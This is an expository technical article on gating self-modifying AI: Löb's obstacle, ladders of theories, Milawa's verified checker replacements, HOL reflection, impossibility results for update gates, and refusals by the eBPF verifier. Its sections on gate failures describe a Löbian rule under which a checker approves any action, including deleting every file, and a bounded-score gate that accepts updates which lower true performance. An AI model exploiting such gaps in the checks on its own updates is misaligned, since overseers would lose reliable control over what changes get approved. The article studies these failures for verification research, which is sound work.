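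Bak's rule lets an agent accept a statement once it knows another agent's proof of it. This works well for proofs that agents have already found, but it covers only one statement at a time, and the obstacle concerns proofs that nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that believes "for every x, I can prove φ(x)" to also believe that φ(x) is true for every x.

First-order arithmetic can prove, for each starting number, that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches zero. It can also prove that it has such a proof for every starting number, but it cannot prove that all the sequences reach zero. A is in the same position when it has to decide about B, with B's possible actions in place of the starting numbers. In Bak's draft, the section on how an agent reflects on its own values is still a to-do item.

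### What normalization can prove

The first two of Bak's conditions conflict if L includes ordinary arithmetic. If L is strongly normalizing, it is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. It also cannot prove that all its programs halt, because L could then prove its own consistency by an elementary argument.

The weaker languages on Bak's list avoid the conflict because they cannot express their own consistency. In System T and System F, this is because types do not mention values. For the same reason, no type in either language can state that a new routine returns the same result as the old one for every list. A certificate for such a routine needs induction and types that can mention programs, and a language with both would normally include enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.

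People who know type theory can easily miss this. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* saw no danger in the formula "if there is a proof of a contradiction, then a contradiction", because type theorists routinely use such formulas to say that something has no proof. The commenter withdrew the objection after recognizing the formula as a case of Löb's theorem. A dependent type theory can express the type corresponding to this formula, but if the theory is consistent, no program has that type.

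Bak was right to doubt his second condition. An agent can check a certificate without a proof of consistency, and such a proof would not generally be enough to approve a successor, because a consistent logic can still prove false statements. For example, if T is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "T is inconsistent". For line 2 in the example of A and B, A needs to know that T's theorems about safety are true.

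Without the second condition, Bak's agents share a logic that none of them can prove reliable. This can be a reasonable design, but it works equally well with set theory. Strong normalization gives people good reason to believe that L is consistent, but it does not help an agent written in L prove line 2.

The language in which engineers write the checker makes even less difference. To trust B's decisions, A would need to know three things:

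- B's checker answers every proposal.
- B's checker accepts only valid certificates in T.
- Whatever T proves about safety is true.

Writing the checker in a total language guarantees that it halts on every input. If the checker is written correctly, the certificate logic T can also prove that it accepts only valid proofs, because this claim concerns only what the checker's code does with a text. Sozeau and colleagues proved such a result for most of Coq, taking normalization as an axiom. Löb's theorem blocks only a third claim, that whatever T proves is true, which does not mention the checker. Rewriting a checker from C into System T therefore does not change this obstacle if the certificates are still in ZFC.

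### Ladders of theories

A stronger language can prove that a weaker one normalizes. Barras and Werner, for example, used Coq to prove this for the calculus of constructions. An agent that uses the stronger language then knows that the weaker one is consistent, which is enough for an important class of certificates.

Suppose a consistent logic with basic arithmetic proves that the budget b is between 0 and 100 after every finite sequence of steps. If the theorem were false, b would be outside that range after some particular sequence. The logic could prove this too, by a step-by-step calculation, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent logic of this kind therefore never proves a false statement of the form "for every t, a certain finite calculation gives the right answer".

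Safety properties usually have this form. The statement "every request eventually gets a reply" does not, because no finite calculation can show that a reply never comes. But engineers can often replace it with one that has this form, such as "every request with n pages gets a reply within n + 1 steps".

The drawback is the same as for T7. Each successor gets a weaker language, the sequence of successors eventually ends, and no system in it can prove that the strongest language normalizes.

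Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite sequence of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each theory has axioms by which the next theory's theorems are true. The obvious version is inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so T0 can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T0 into a proof in T1. T0 then proves that its own theorems are true, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

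They repaired this by adding a condition to the axioms at each level n, that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, a weaker theory can verify the condition for each particular n but cannot prove it for all n, so it cannot raise every index. The resulting theories are consistent, and every agent can approve the next one. But they also prove that ZFC is inconsistent, so an agent that uses them would start with a false belief that almost no mathematician holds.

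Fallenstein and Soares describe a better sequence, which Fallenstein had found in 2013. Each theory proves only true statements, and each can prove that the next theory's theorems are true when they have the form "this checkable property holds at every time". One such property is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can therefore justify an unlimited series of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares also show how to put a comparison of long-term utility into this form, if the utilities are computable and later ones count for less. However, an agent cannot rely in this way on its successor's theorems of other forms. They consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

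### Willard's self-verifying theories

Some logics with too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply can prove their own consistency. *Self-verifying axiom systems* (1993) introduced logics of this kind. Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they treat multiplication as a partial function, one that might not always have a result. Such a logic can prove that 6 × 7 = 42 but not that every two numbers have a product. Still, these logics prove more statements of the form "every number has this checkable property" than first-order arithmetic does.

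Multiplication matters to Gödel's argument because the argument encodes texts as numbers, and the code for two joined texts is roughly as large as the product of their codes. A logic that cannot prove that products exist therefore cannot prove that the texts in the argument exist. Willard's *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* builds arithmetic from subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than the one they start from.

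How much arithmetic a logic must give up depends on the kind of proof. A logic that gives up only the proof that every two numbers have a product can prove that certain restricted proofs, broadly those without lemmas, never lead to a contradiction. Willard also gives up the proof that every two numbers have a sum in order to cover ordinary step-by-step proofs, the format of the certificates discussed so far. *An exploration of the partial respects ...* presents a compromise that can still prove every two numbers have a sum, but allows the rule "from P and P → Q, infer Q" only for formulas of very simple logical form.

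These are serious drawbacks for a software checker. System T can define multiplication in two lines, and every program in System T halts, but a logic of Willard's kind cannot prove that this multiplication program always returns a result. It also could not prove that the number n³ × s always exists, so it could not use this formula to bound a proof checker's running time. Avoiding lemmas to stay within the restricted proofs could make certificates enormously longer.

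Even then, A could not approve B. Willard notes that his systems are too weak to prove their canonical reflection principle, which says that whatever the system proves is true, and A needs this principle for line 2. In the forum discussion *Trivial Mathematics as a Path Forward*, participants considered weak mathematics of this kind as a basis for self-improving AI, and one asked whether anyone had constructed a specific self-verifying theory. Willard has constructed several, but they do not remove this obstacle.

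### Trusting a logic without proving it sound

Another response is to stop requiring T to prove that its own theorems are true. No reasoner can justify all its rules using only those rules, so some people think the obstacle comes from a bad definition of trust, under which an agent cannot trust even itself. They argue that if A relies on T when acting on its own proofs, without first proving T sound, it has no reason to treat B's proofs differently.

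Critics ask what such an agent would do differently from A. If it adds "T is sound" to its axioms, it has the logic T1, and can approve a successor that uses T but not one that uses T1. If it adds "T together with this axiom is sound", its logic is inconsistent. The critics also point out that accepting a proof after reading it is much easier than giving control to a program whose proofs do not exist yet. They are right that the change of attitude does not help an agent built to require line 3, but engineers can build an agent that requires something else.

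The simplest way is to keep the checker and require a certificate for each risky action when B is about to take it. B may then use any reasoning method, even a stronger logic or no logic at all, because the checker examines only the certificate. A never has to approve proofs it hasn't seen, but B must find a proof for every risky action, and must wait or use the default when it finds none.

Engineers can sometimes avoid even this by having the program test the property directly. Suppose B's delete routine first checks for another copy of the file and stops if there is none. T can then prove line 3 from that routine's code, whatever the rest of B concludes, and A can approve B with an ordinary certificate. The budget loop works the same way because it never pays out more than is left. Löb's theorem matters only when an action's safety depends on the truth of something the successor will prove.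 A direct test is possible only for properties the program can check when it acts, which excludes properties like "this new code will never leak a password".

A harder case is an update that replaces the checker itself, for example with a faster one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that one flexible rule would permit everything. Under this rule, an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. T proves from the rule's wording that if T proves x is acceptable, then x is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that x is acceptable, whatever x is, so a checker with this rule could approve even the deletion of every file.

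A sound rule refers to a fixed standard. The engineers leave the code that carries out actions unchanged, and let it replace the checker only if the present checker accepts a proof of this statement:

```
for every statement s and certificate c,
if the new checker accepts c as a proof of s,
then T proves s
```

T can prove that every statement a well-made new checker accepts has a proof in T, because this requires only that the proof exists, not that the accepted statement is true. The theorem prover Milawa replaces its checker on this basis. The argument repeats for every later replacement, so everything that any checker in the series accepts has a proof in T, and the logic never gets weaker. The engineers still have to believe that T's theorems are true, as they did for the first checker.

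Under this rule, no successor can adopt a stronger logic unless people approve it, and an inconsistency in T would affect every generation. The fixed logic seems a minor limitation for certificates about ordinary software, because their proofs mostly use induction on numbers, lists and program steps, and set theory goes far beyond that.

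## Has a checker ever verified and installed its own replacement?

Yes. The theorem prover Milawa starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it ten times. Before each replacement, the checker in use has to accept a proof about the new one.

*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a theorem prover designed so that its shortcuts could be proved reliable in advance and then used directly. Theorem provers are large programs with many shortcuts, and a bug in one can lead the prover to accept a false formula as a theorem. Some provers avoid this by justifying every result in elementary steps that a small, trusted part of the program checks, but this can be slow. Davis designed all of Milawa's replacements, so the project tests the checking of updates but not an AI system's ability to invent them.

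### Termination proofs and the kernel

Milawa's logic describes a small functional language similar to that of the prover ACL2. It has no types, and its only data are natural numbers, symbols and pairs. Every built-in function returns a result on every input. Addition, for example, treats anything that is not a number as zero. A user can add a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates. Otherwise someone could define

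```
f x = 1 + f x
```

and the definition would state that some number equals its own successor, which contradicts a theorem of the logic.

Turner's rule for recursion tests the text of a definition, whereas Milawa's requires the user to choose a measure of the function's arguments and prove that every recursive call lowers it. Euclid's algorithm, as usually written, breaks Turner's rule but would satisfy Milawa's with the second number as the measure.

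The measure can also be an ordinal. Ordinals continue the counting sequence past all the natural numbers, first with ω, then ω + 1, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Milawa allows every ordinal that one can write with finitely many sums and powers of ω, which are the ordinals below ε₀ (epsilon-zero). Like natural numbers, they cannot decrease forever. Goodstein sequences show why the larger ones are useful. In the sequence that starts from 4, we can replace the base of each number with ω:

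```
 4 = 2^2                 ω^ω
26 = 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2     ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2
41 = 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1     ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1
```

The ordinals assigned to a Goodstein sequence decrease even while its numbers grow, so the sequence must end. In principle, a Milawa user could therefore define the Goodstein function, which System T cannot express.

Milawa's kernel, the part its users have to trust, has about 1,700 lines of Lisp. According to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015), about 800 of those lines make up the Level 1 proof checker, whose functions all belong to Milawa's logic, and the rest is mainly a loop that reads commands. The command `def` adds a function with its termination proof, `verify` adds a theorem with its proof, and `switch` replaces the proof checker.

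In Milawa, the host language, the logic of the certificates and the language of the object program are nearly the same. The old checker, the new checker and everything else the proof is about are functions in Milawa's logic. Only the command loop uses Lisp features that the logic lacks.

### From Level 1 to Level 2

A Level 1 proof is a tree of steps. Each step names a rule, states a conclusion and contains the proofs of its premises. The rules are so elementary that it takes two further steps to turn "A or B" into "B or A":

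```
1.  A or B          given
2.  (not A) or A    basic rule
3.  B or A          cut, from 1 and 2
```

The cut rule infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "(not A) or C", and here C is A. The Level 2 checker accepts the exchange as a single step. In simplified form, its test of a step is

```
ok2 s = if rule s == "commute-or"
        then swapped (premise s)
                     (conclusion s)
        else ok1 s
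```

Here `ok1` is the Level 1 test, and `swapped` checks that the premise has the form "A or B" and the conclusion is "B or A". The real Level 2 checker has 26 new rules like this one.

The user first adds the new checker with `def`, which requires a proof that it halts on every input. The kernel then requires a theorem called the fidelity claim:

```
for every x, axioms, theorems and table,
if level2 accepts x,
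then there is a p such that
     level1 accepts p, and
     p has the same conclusion as x
```

The table lists the functions defined so far and how many arguments each takes. The claim covers every list of axioms, so it still applies after users define more functions.

To prove the claim, Davis wrote a function for each new rule that converts a Level 2 step into Level 1 steps. For the exchange rule, this function takes a Level 1 proof of "A or B" and adds lines 2 and 3 above. Davis then proved that the result is a well-formed proof, that its conclusion is "B or A", and that Level 1 accepts it. By induction on the tree, everything that Level 2 accepts has a Level 1 proof. Milawa never has to build that proof because Davis has proved that it exists, as Moore points out in *Milawa*.

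Milawa's logic has no symbol for "there is", so the actual claim uses a function w. An axiom states that if a formula has a proof, w returns one. No program that always halts can compute w, because such a program could decide which formulas have proofs, which is impossible. We can still reason about w in the logic, but the checker can never run it, so the kernel's Lisp definition of w only reports an error.

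Once the kernel has accepted the fidelity claim as a theorem, the user can enter `switch level2`. From then on, the kernel uses Level 2 to check theorems and termination proofs. The claim is about the function that the axioms define, but the kernel runs a compiled Lisp program. If the two differed, the kernel could install a program other than the one the proof covers, so it produces both from one text and prevents users from redefining the program later.

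The fidelity claim ensures only that the new checker does not accept too much. Davis and Myreen note that a checker that rejected every proof would be safe but useless. A kernel that switched to it could accept no new theorems, so it could switch again only to a checker whose fidelity claim it had already accepted.

### Up to Level 11

Turning "(A or B) or C" into "A or (B or C)" takes eight steps at Level 1 and one at Level 2. Shorter proofs at each level make it practical to prove the fidelity of the next, more powerful checker. Level 3 adds rules about equality, Level 7 adds case splitting, and Levels 9 and 10 add rewriting, which simplifies formulas with equations that the user has already proved. At Level 11, a single step can apply a series of the prover's methods.

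Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one theorem, which states that the equations Milawa finds by calculation, such as 5! = 120, always have Level 1 proofs. They measured the size of each proof by the number of pairs in its data:

| Level | Time to build (seconds) | Size (million pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | 2,879 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 7 | 768 | 222 | 1,874 |
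| 9 | 167 | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | 8 | 27 | 163 |

Checking took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. At Level 1, the attempt to build the proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

The prover that became Level 11 found the fidelity proofs for all the levels before anyone had reason to trust it. Davis compares relying on a prover to verify itself to asking someone, "Do you ever lie?" The prover therefore had to write out each proof in the format of the level below, and the kernel checked these proofs from Level 1 upward. An AI system that proposes its own updates could play the same role as this untrusted prover.

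### Why Löb's theorem does not prevent the switch

The fidelity claim is that everything Level 2 accepts has a Level 1 proof. Löb's theorem does not block this claim, because it does not require that what Level 2 accepts is true. Each higher level has a similar claim that refers directly to Level 1, so every theorem Level 11 accepts has a Level 1 proof, though perhaps one too long for any computer to store. The replacements shorten proofs without strengthening the logic.

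A checker for a stronger logic would fail this test. Suppose Level 12 also accepted, as an axiom, the statement that Milawa's logic is consistent. Its fidelity claim would imply that this statement has a Level 1 proof, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no such proof exists. The claim would be false, so if Milawa's theorems are true, the kernel could not accept it.

The switch is safe only if the logic is consistent and everything it proves about which proofs exist is true. If we again add the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent logic T, the extended logic is consistent but proves that every formula has a proof in it. It can then prove the fidelity claim of any checker, including one that accepts "0 = 1".

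In a strongly normalizing language where proofs are programs, normalization can provide this assurance. A proof of the fidelity claim would be a program that takes x and returns p and a proof that Level 1 accepts p. If the program used no extra axioms, running it would produce an actual p. Milawa's proofs are not programs of this kind, so its users need another reason to trust its claims about proofs.

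### The proof in HOL4 and the machine code

Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a proof assistant whose higher-order logic is stronger than Milawa's, to prove that every theorem of Milawa's logic is true. Milawa could not have proved this about itself. Other researchers had already proved in HOL4 that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases forever, and the soundness of Milawa's rule for induction on ordinals follows almost directly from this.

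They then proved that whichever checker the kernel is using accepts only formulas that have proofs in Milawa's logic. The kernel's test of the fidelity claim is enough to keep this true after each switch.

The kernel also needs a Lisp system to run it, and ordinary Lisp systems have far more code than the kernel. Myreen and Davis (2011), in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*, presented Jitawa to replace them. Jitawa compiles Lisp functions to machine code as users define them, including each new proof checker. An earlier Lisp system that Myreen had verified was too slow and could not use enough memory. By 2015, Jitawa had 8,200 lines of machine code proved correct in HOL4, plus a small unverified program that allocates memory and starts the verified code.

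The final theorem is that Milawa, when run on Jitawa, halts on every input and either reports an error or prints only true formulas. A version of Jitawa that always reported an error would also satisfy this theorem, but the real one completes all ten replacements without an error.

The work exposed two minor bugs in the kernel, although Davis had written it to be obviously correct and many careful people had read it. One was an omission in the initial table of functions. The other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen do not see how anyone could use either bug to prove a false statement. Users still have to trust HOL4, the operating system, and the proof's description of the processor.

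Davis and Myreen also found that a logic can sometimes accept a function without a termination proof. The earlier program `search p n` returns n if n has the property p and otherwise calls itself on n+1, so it may run forever. But its equation is true of a function that returns 0 whenever no number from n upward has the property, so adding the equation as an axiom causes no contradiction. They proved that such an axiom is safe to add whenever the recursive call is the last thing a function does. They left this feature out of the kernel because a checker defined without a termination proof might never halt.

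### The cost of ten replacements

The proofs for all the levels contain 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and take up 8.4 gigabytes. The step to Level 2 accounts for 1.7 gigabytes, mostly groundwork about lists and logic that later steps reuse. According to Davis, checking everything in 2009 took 13.8 hours on a home computer and 31.2 hours on a server. Jitawa takes five days, about eight times as long as a standard Lisp system. Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four years of one person's work.

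The size of a certificate depended heavily on how Davis organized the proof. At Level 6, each step of the case-splitting method required a proof covering several possible forms of the result, and these cases multiplied. One attempt reached 78 billion pairs. Davis then put the choice between cases into a separate function, so most of the proof could ignore it, and the final version had 759 million pairs. A gate with a fixed limit on certificate size might therefore refuse a good update only because the proposer had organized its proof badly.

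### Reflection in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Kumar studied self-replacing systems using HOL4 in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. A simple rule would allow a new version only if it is proved safe until the next replacement and a check shows that the replacement mechanism is unchanged. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to let new versions change the mechanism. The current system must then infer that a new version is safe from the existence of a proof that it is, and Löb's theorem prevents a logic from justifying this inference for its own proofs.

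Their solution assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist. The size of such a set is called a strongly inaccessible cardinal, and the set is large enough to contain a complete model of higher-order logic, in which every theorem of ordinary higher-order logic is true. In general, trusting proofs that assume n of these cardinals requires n + 1 of them, nested inside each other. If n were fixed, this would be another sequence of theories that eventually ends.

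Fallenstein and Kumar avoid this by leaving the number of updates as a variable t. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and all later versions that it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t nested cardinals. The system installs v only if it has a proof of the first statement below, and from the existence of that proof it can conclude the second:

```
for every t, if L(t),   then Safe(t, v)
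for every t, if L(t+1), then Safe(t, v)
```

The second statement requires one more cardinal. But if the new version is safe for t updates, the present one is safe for t + 1, because installing the new version is itself an update. The extra cardinal and the extra update cancel out, so every version can use the same rule. The engineers must assume L(t) for every t, which ordinary set theory cannot prove.

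They also suggest an extensible version of HOL in which a new checker would need a proof that everything it accepts is true. Unlike Milawa's test, this requirement could admit some true principles that the old checker's rules cannot prove. But the logic that justifies the new checker must still be stronger than the new checker's own logic.

*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains three reviews of this work that Open Philanthropy commissioned while considering a grant to MIRI. The external reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose system that could reason about proof checkers that reason about further proof checkers, to any depth. But the reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program and had apparently not built a proof checker inside HOL that could run on certificates.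 Milawa had a working checker and a series of real replacements, though for an easier problem.

Two internal reviewers doubted that the work would matter for AI, because they expected AI systems to use heuristics or probabilities instead of proofs. One suggested that a system could improve some of its parts separately, as long as each part kept some fairly weak properties. Replying for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) said that its researchers had tried a modular approach and it had not solved their problem. He also argued that heuristics are unlikely to work well if they approximate a method that fails. The aim was to encourage better verification tools and to understand reasoning about oneself, not to build AI systems out of theorem provers. Soares agreed with the external reviewer's assessment and reported that the follow-up project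 was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

Milawa is a working example of the modular approach, and the fidelity claim is the property each new part must have. It does not answer Soares's wider question of how a system could justify relying on its own logic, because people decide whether to rely on Milawa's logic, with the help of HOL4.

### Which changes the pattern covers

A system that followed Milawa's pattern could install faster checkers, checkers with new rules, and checkers that read new kinds of certificate. Milawa's Level 8, for example, lets a record of how the prover simplified a formula replace an ordinary proof. The `switch` command cannot replace the command loop, the wording of the fidelity claim or the software that runs the kernel. Moving Milawa to Jitawa made its checker more trustworthy, but the correctness proof had to come from HOL4.

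The pattern does not allow a stronger logic, even a sound one. It does not cover a change of goal either, because the fidelity claim only compares what two checkers accept as proved. Suppose the earlier agent, which may delete a file only if another copy exists, proposes a policy of deleting any file that nobody has opened for a year. A new checker could be perfectly faithful to the old one, but that would not show whether the new policy is acceptable. An ordinary certificate can show that a new policy permits only deletions that the old one permitted. No such certificate exists here, because the new policy would permit deleting the only copy of a file, so people would have to decide whether to allow the change.

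## Which safe changes would be refused, and is that an acceptable price?

Any automatic gate that always reaches a decision and never approves a bad change will refuse some good ones, whatever language engineers write it in. A total language causes further refusals only if the agent's own code must be in that language too. Experience with Linux suggests that most refusals of safe code happen because the gate's built-in reasoning is too weak, and that much of the refused code can pass with proofs attached. Refusing safe changes is usually acceptable if the old code can safely keep running while the proposer tries again.

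### A program that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues prove that some refusals are unavoidable by using a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts on the input 0 and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. Suppose the running agent p outputs 0, so that only an update scoring 1 would be an improvement. The proposer submits this program:

```
q x = if gate p q == accept
      then 0 else 1
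```

Here `gate p q` is the gate's verdict on replacing p with q, so q runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text this way. Since the gate always halts, q does too.

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. The gate has approved a change that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. The gate has refused a real improvement, so it is not complete.

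A sound gate must therefore reject q, which makes q a good update that it refused.

The proof assumes nothing about the gate except that it halts. Engineers could write the gate in C, System T or Coq, and q could still contain a copy of it. The gate has to halt whether the host language is total or Turing-complete, so the choice of language neither causes nor prevents this failure.

Moser and colleagues also consider gates that flip coins and give the wrong answer at most a third of the time. If every sequence of flips leads to an answer, an ordinary program could try all the sequences and return the more likely answer. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code from the proposer makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

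The result is closely related to Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program which is the case. Once p is fixed, "q scores higher than p" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is almost a restatement of Rice's, but their proof also produces a specific program that the gate gets wrong. A gate can still decide some properties of the text for every program, such as its length or whether it obeys Turner's rule for recursion.

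One might hope to escape by requiring the agent's code to be total. For the score above this would work, because a gate in a stronger language could run q on 0 and look at the result. But safety usually concerns every input. Take any program m in a Turing-complete language and define

```
f n = if m halts within n steps
      then 1 else 0
```

System T can express a function f that, on input n, runs a program m for n steps and returns 1 if m has halted by then and 0 otherwise. f returns 0 on every input exactly when m never halts. A gate that could always determine whether a System T program ever returns 1 would therefore solve the halting problem, so even a gate that checks only total programs has to refuse some safe ones.

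### Safe changes without a proof

A gate that reads certificates has more information than the code of p and q alone. Moser and colleagues show, by comparing two lists, that it still fails to accept infinitely many real improvements.

A machine could list every update the gate would ever accept by trying all possible certificates in turn, but no machine could list all the real improvements, because such a list would solve the halting problem. Let q be a program that always outputs 1 and, for any program m, let p be the program that runs m and then outputs 1. Then q is an improvement on p exactly when m never halts. To find out whether m halts, one could run it while checking the list, and eventually either m would halt or the pair (p, q) would appear. The gate's list must therefore lack infinitely many real improvements, because if it lacked only finitely many, a programmer could complete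 it by adding the missing pairs by hand.

In that argument, the obstacle is proving that the old program fails. With safety properties, it can be proving that the new program behaves well. Suppose no update may ever delete the file `ledger`, let T be the logic of the certificates, and consider a program that starts with `hunt 0`:

```
hunt n = if n encodes a proof in T
            that 0 = 1
         then delete ledger
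         else hunt (n+1)
```

If T is consistent, there is no such proof, so the program searches forever and the file is safe. But T can't prove that the program never deletes the file, because that would yield a proof in T of T's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The gate therefore has to refuse this safe program, however clever the proposer is. Engineers could move to a stronger logic that proves T consistent, but the same construction would produce a safe program that the stronger logic can't prove safe.

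### Bounded evaluation

Engineers can get a sound and complete gate by settling for a score that a program can compute. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score, which counts a result only if it arrives within a fixed number of steps, say 1,000. The gate runs p and q for up to 1,000 steps each and compares their scores. Engineers can write this gate in a total language by using fuel. The gate can also search a finite list of proposals if producing each one also has a step limit.

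The program that does the opposite is no longer a problem. To output 1, it would first have to run the gate, which simulates up to 1,000 steps of the program. The program would run out of time and score 0, so rejecting it would be correct.

However, the guarantee concerns only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. With six tasks and a limit of 1,000 steps, version i solves the first i tasks immediately and fails the last i. On the tasks in between it idles for 1,001 steps and then gives the right answer:

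```
version  fast  slow  failed  bounded  true
   0       0     6      0       0       6
   1       1     4      1       1       5
   2       2     2      2       2       4
   3       3     0      3       3       3
```

The gate accepts all three updates, and the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as before. None of these programs refers to the gate or exploits a bug in it. A later test with a higher limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time.

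The engineers could have stopped the decline at the first step by requiring a certificate, a proof that the new version solves every task the old one solves. Version 1 would have had no certificate because it fails the last task, which version 0 solves slowly.

### Four causes of refusal

A gate that reads certificates may refuse a safe change for several reasons, which call for different remedies:

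| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The logic has no proof | `hunt`, which searches for a contradiction | A stronger logic |
| Nobody found the proof | A correct loop whose invariant the proposer missed | A better prover or more time |
| The termination test does not recognize that the program halts | Fast exponentiation that halves its argument | A rewritten program or a more flexible test |
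| The permitted language cannot express the change | The Goodstein function in System T | A wider language |

Missing proofs are just as much of a problem when every program is written in a Turing-complete language. Restricting the language adds only the termination test and the limit on what programs can express. Engineers who write only the checker in a total language face these restrictions once, while writing it. An agent written in Python, with certificates about Python programs, never has to satisfy Turner's rule.

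If the agent's code must also be total, every update has to meet the language's restrictions. Turner estimates that about a fifth of ordinary algorithms would need rewriting, and by Blum's theorem some programs could become enormously longer. Requiring a termination proof alongside the code, as in Milawa, is more flexible than a syntactic check, but someone has to find the proof.

These causes are easy to confuse from outside because the gate refuses the change in every case. An experiment in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes failing to find a solution from using a language that does not contain one.

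Lu's agent repairs small programs that combine true-or-false inputs. With eight inputs, a program is a tree of seven nodes. Four nodes each combine two inputs, two more combine those four results, and the root combines the final two. Every node starts as AND, and the agent may change a node to OR or XOR (exclusive or) if it has permission to edit that node. A verifier compares each candidate with the target's complete table of results. If the candidate is wrong, the verifier returns a combination of inputs on which it fails.

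With permission to edit only the four lowest nodes, the agent can reach 3^4 = 81 different targets. With permission to edit all seven, it can reach 3^7 = 2,187. Lu compared a search that tries candidates in a fixed order with one that skips any candidate inconsistent with an earlier counterexample:

| Editable nodes | Reachable targets | Average checks, fixed order | Average checks, using counterexamples |
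|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest four | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

The better search cut the number of checks by about 99% in the larger space, but it added no targets in either space.

Lu also proves that the narrow permissions exclude a particular target, which returns 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. For the input 11110000, the target returns 1. The right half of the tree receives only zeros, and AND, OR and XOR all return 0 when both inputs are 0, so the right half returns 0. The root is still AND, so the program returns 0 whatever the left half does. No search method can repair this program without permission to edit the root.

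The searchers in this experiment are simple procedures, not AI models, and the permissions are far narrower than any total language. Few practical updates would need a function that System T leaves out. Limits on which files or settings an agent may edit are more likely to block useful changes. Engineers may also set such limits on purpose, to protect parts they do not want the agent to change.

### Refusals in the Linux kernel

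The Linux verifier from the Keel example is a gate in daily use, and it is meant to admit only programs that halt. The programs are written in a bytecode language called eBPF, or BPF for short, and the standard version of the verifier checks them without certificates. It follows the possible paths through a program, tracks the values each variable might have, and refuses the program unless it can establish that every memory access is safe and that the program halts.

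At first, BPF programs could not contain loops and had to be short, but kernel developers gradually loosened these limits as users asked for longer and more complicated programs (Alden, 2025, *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*). The verifier still follows ordinary loops one iteration at a time and gives up after a million instructions (Zingerman, 2026, *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*).

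Safe programs often fail this test. In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made only because the verifier refused a safe program. In 27 cases the program exceeded the verifier's limits on size or complexity, so the developers split it up or simplified it. In 22 they had to get the compiler to produce bytecode that the verifier could follow, and in 15 they rearranged the code so that the verifier could track values. Nine cases involved bugs in the verifier. The developers of one system for speeding up a web cache designed it as two programs but had to split it into seven. These counts show what kinds of refusal developers run into, but not what share of safe programs the verifier refuses.

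Proofs can prevent many of these refusals. The patch series *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) proposed BCF, the eBPF Certificate Framework. When the verifier is about to refuse a program, it works back along the path that caused the problem and records exactly how the program calculated each value. It then uses this record to write a condition that would make the step safe. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof of the condition. If a checker inside the kernel finds that the proof is valid, the verifier continues from where it stopped.

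In one of Sun's examples, the verifier refuses a program because of a path that can never occur. In simplified form:

```
w = 0 or -1
w = w AND -134
if w <= -1 and w == -136:
    read an empty register
```

The bitwise AND leaves 0 unchanged and turns −1 into −134, so w can never equal −136 and the program never reads the register. But the verifier keeps only an approximate range for w, which includes −136. The solver's proof that the path is impossible has 715 steps and takes about 17 kilobytes.

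With such proofs, BCF accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had refused, or 79%. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked them in about three seconds. The checker has around 5,000 lines of code, while the solvers, which nobody has to trust, have more than 500,000. The checker still has to be correct, and the unverified one that Keel replaces had errors.

The 79% figure may not hold for other programs. Starovoitov (2025), a kernel maintainer replying to the patch series, looked through many of the files in Sun's collection and found that many failed in similar ways. Sun answered that the collection had 1,588 files, some compiled from the same source, and that 512 remained after removing those that the verifier had analyzed in the same way.

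Most of the error messages in Sun's rough list concern memory access, such as a read that might fall outside the permitted range, although "BPF program is too large" also appears. The refusals in this collection are therefore mainly evidence of weak automatic reasoning, not of the drawbacks of requiring termination. At least 403 of the programs had a proof that the verifier could not find.

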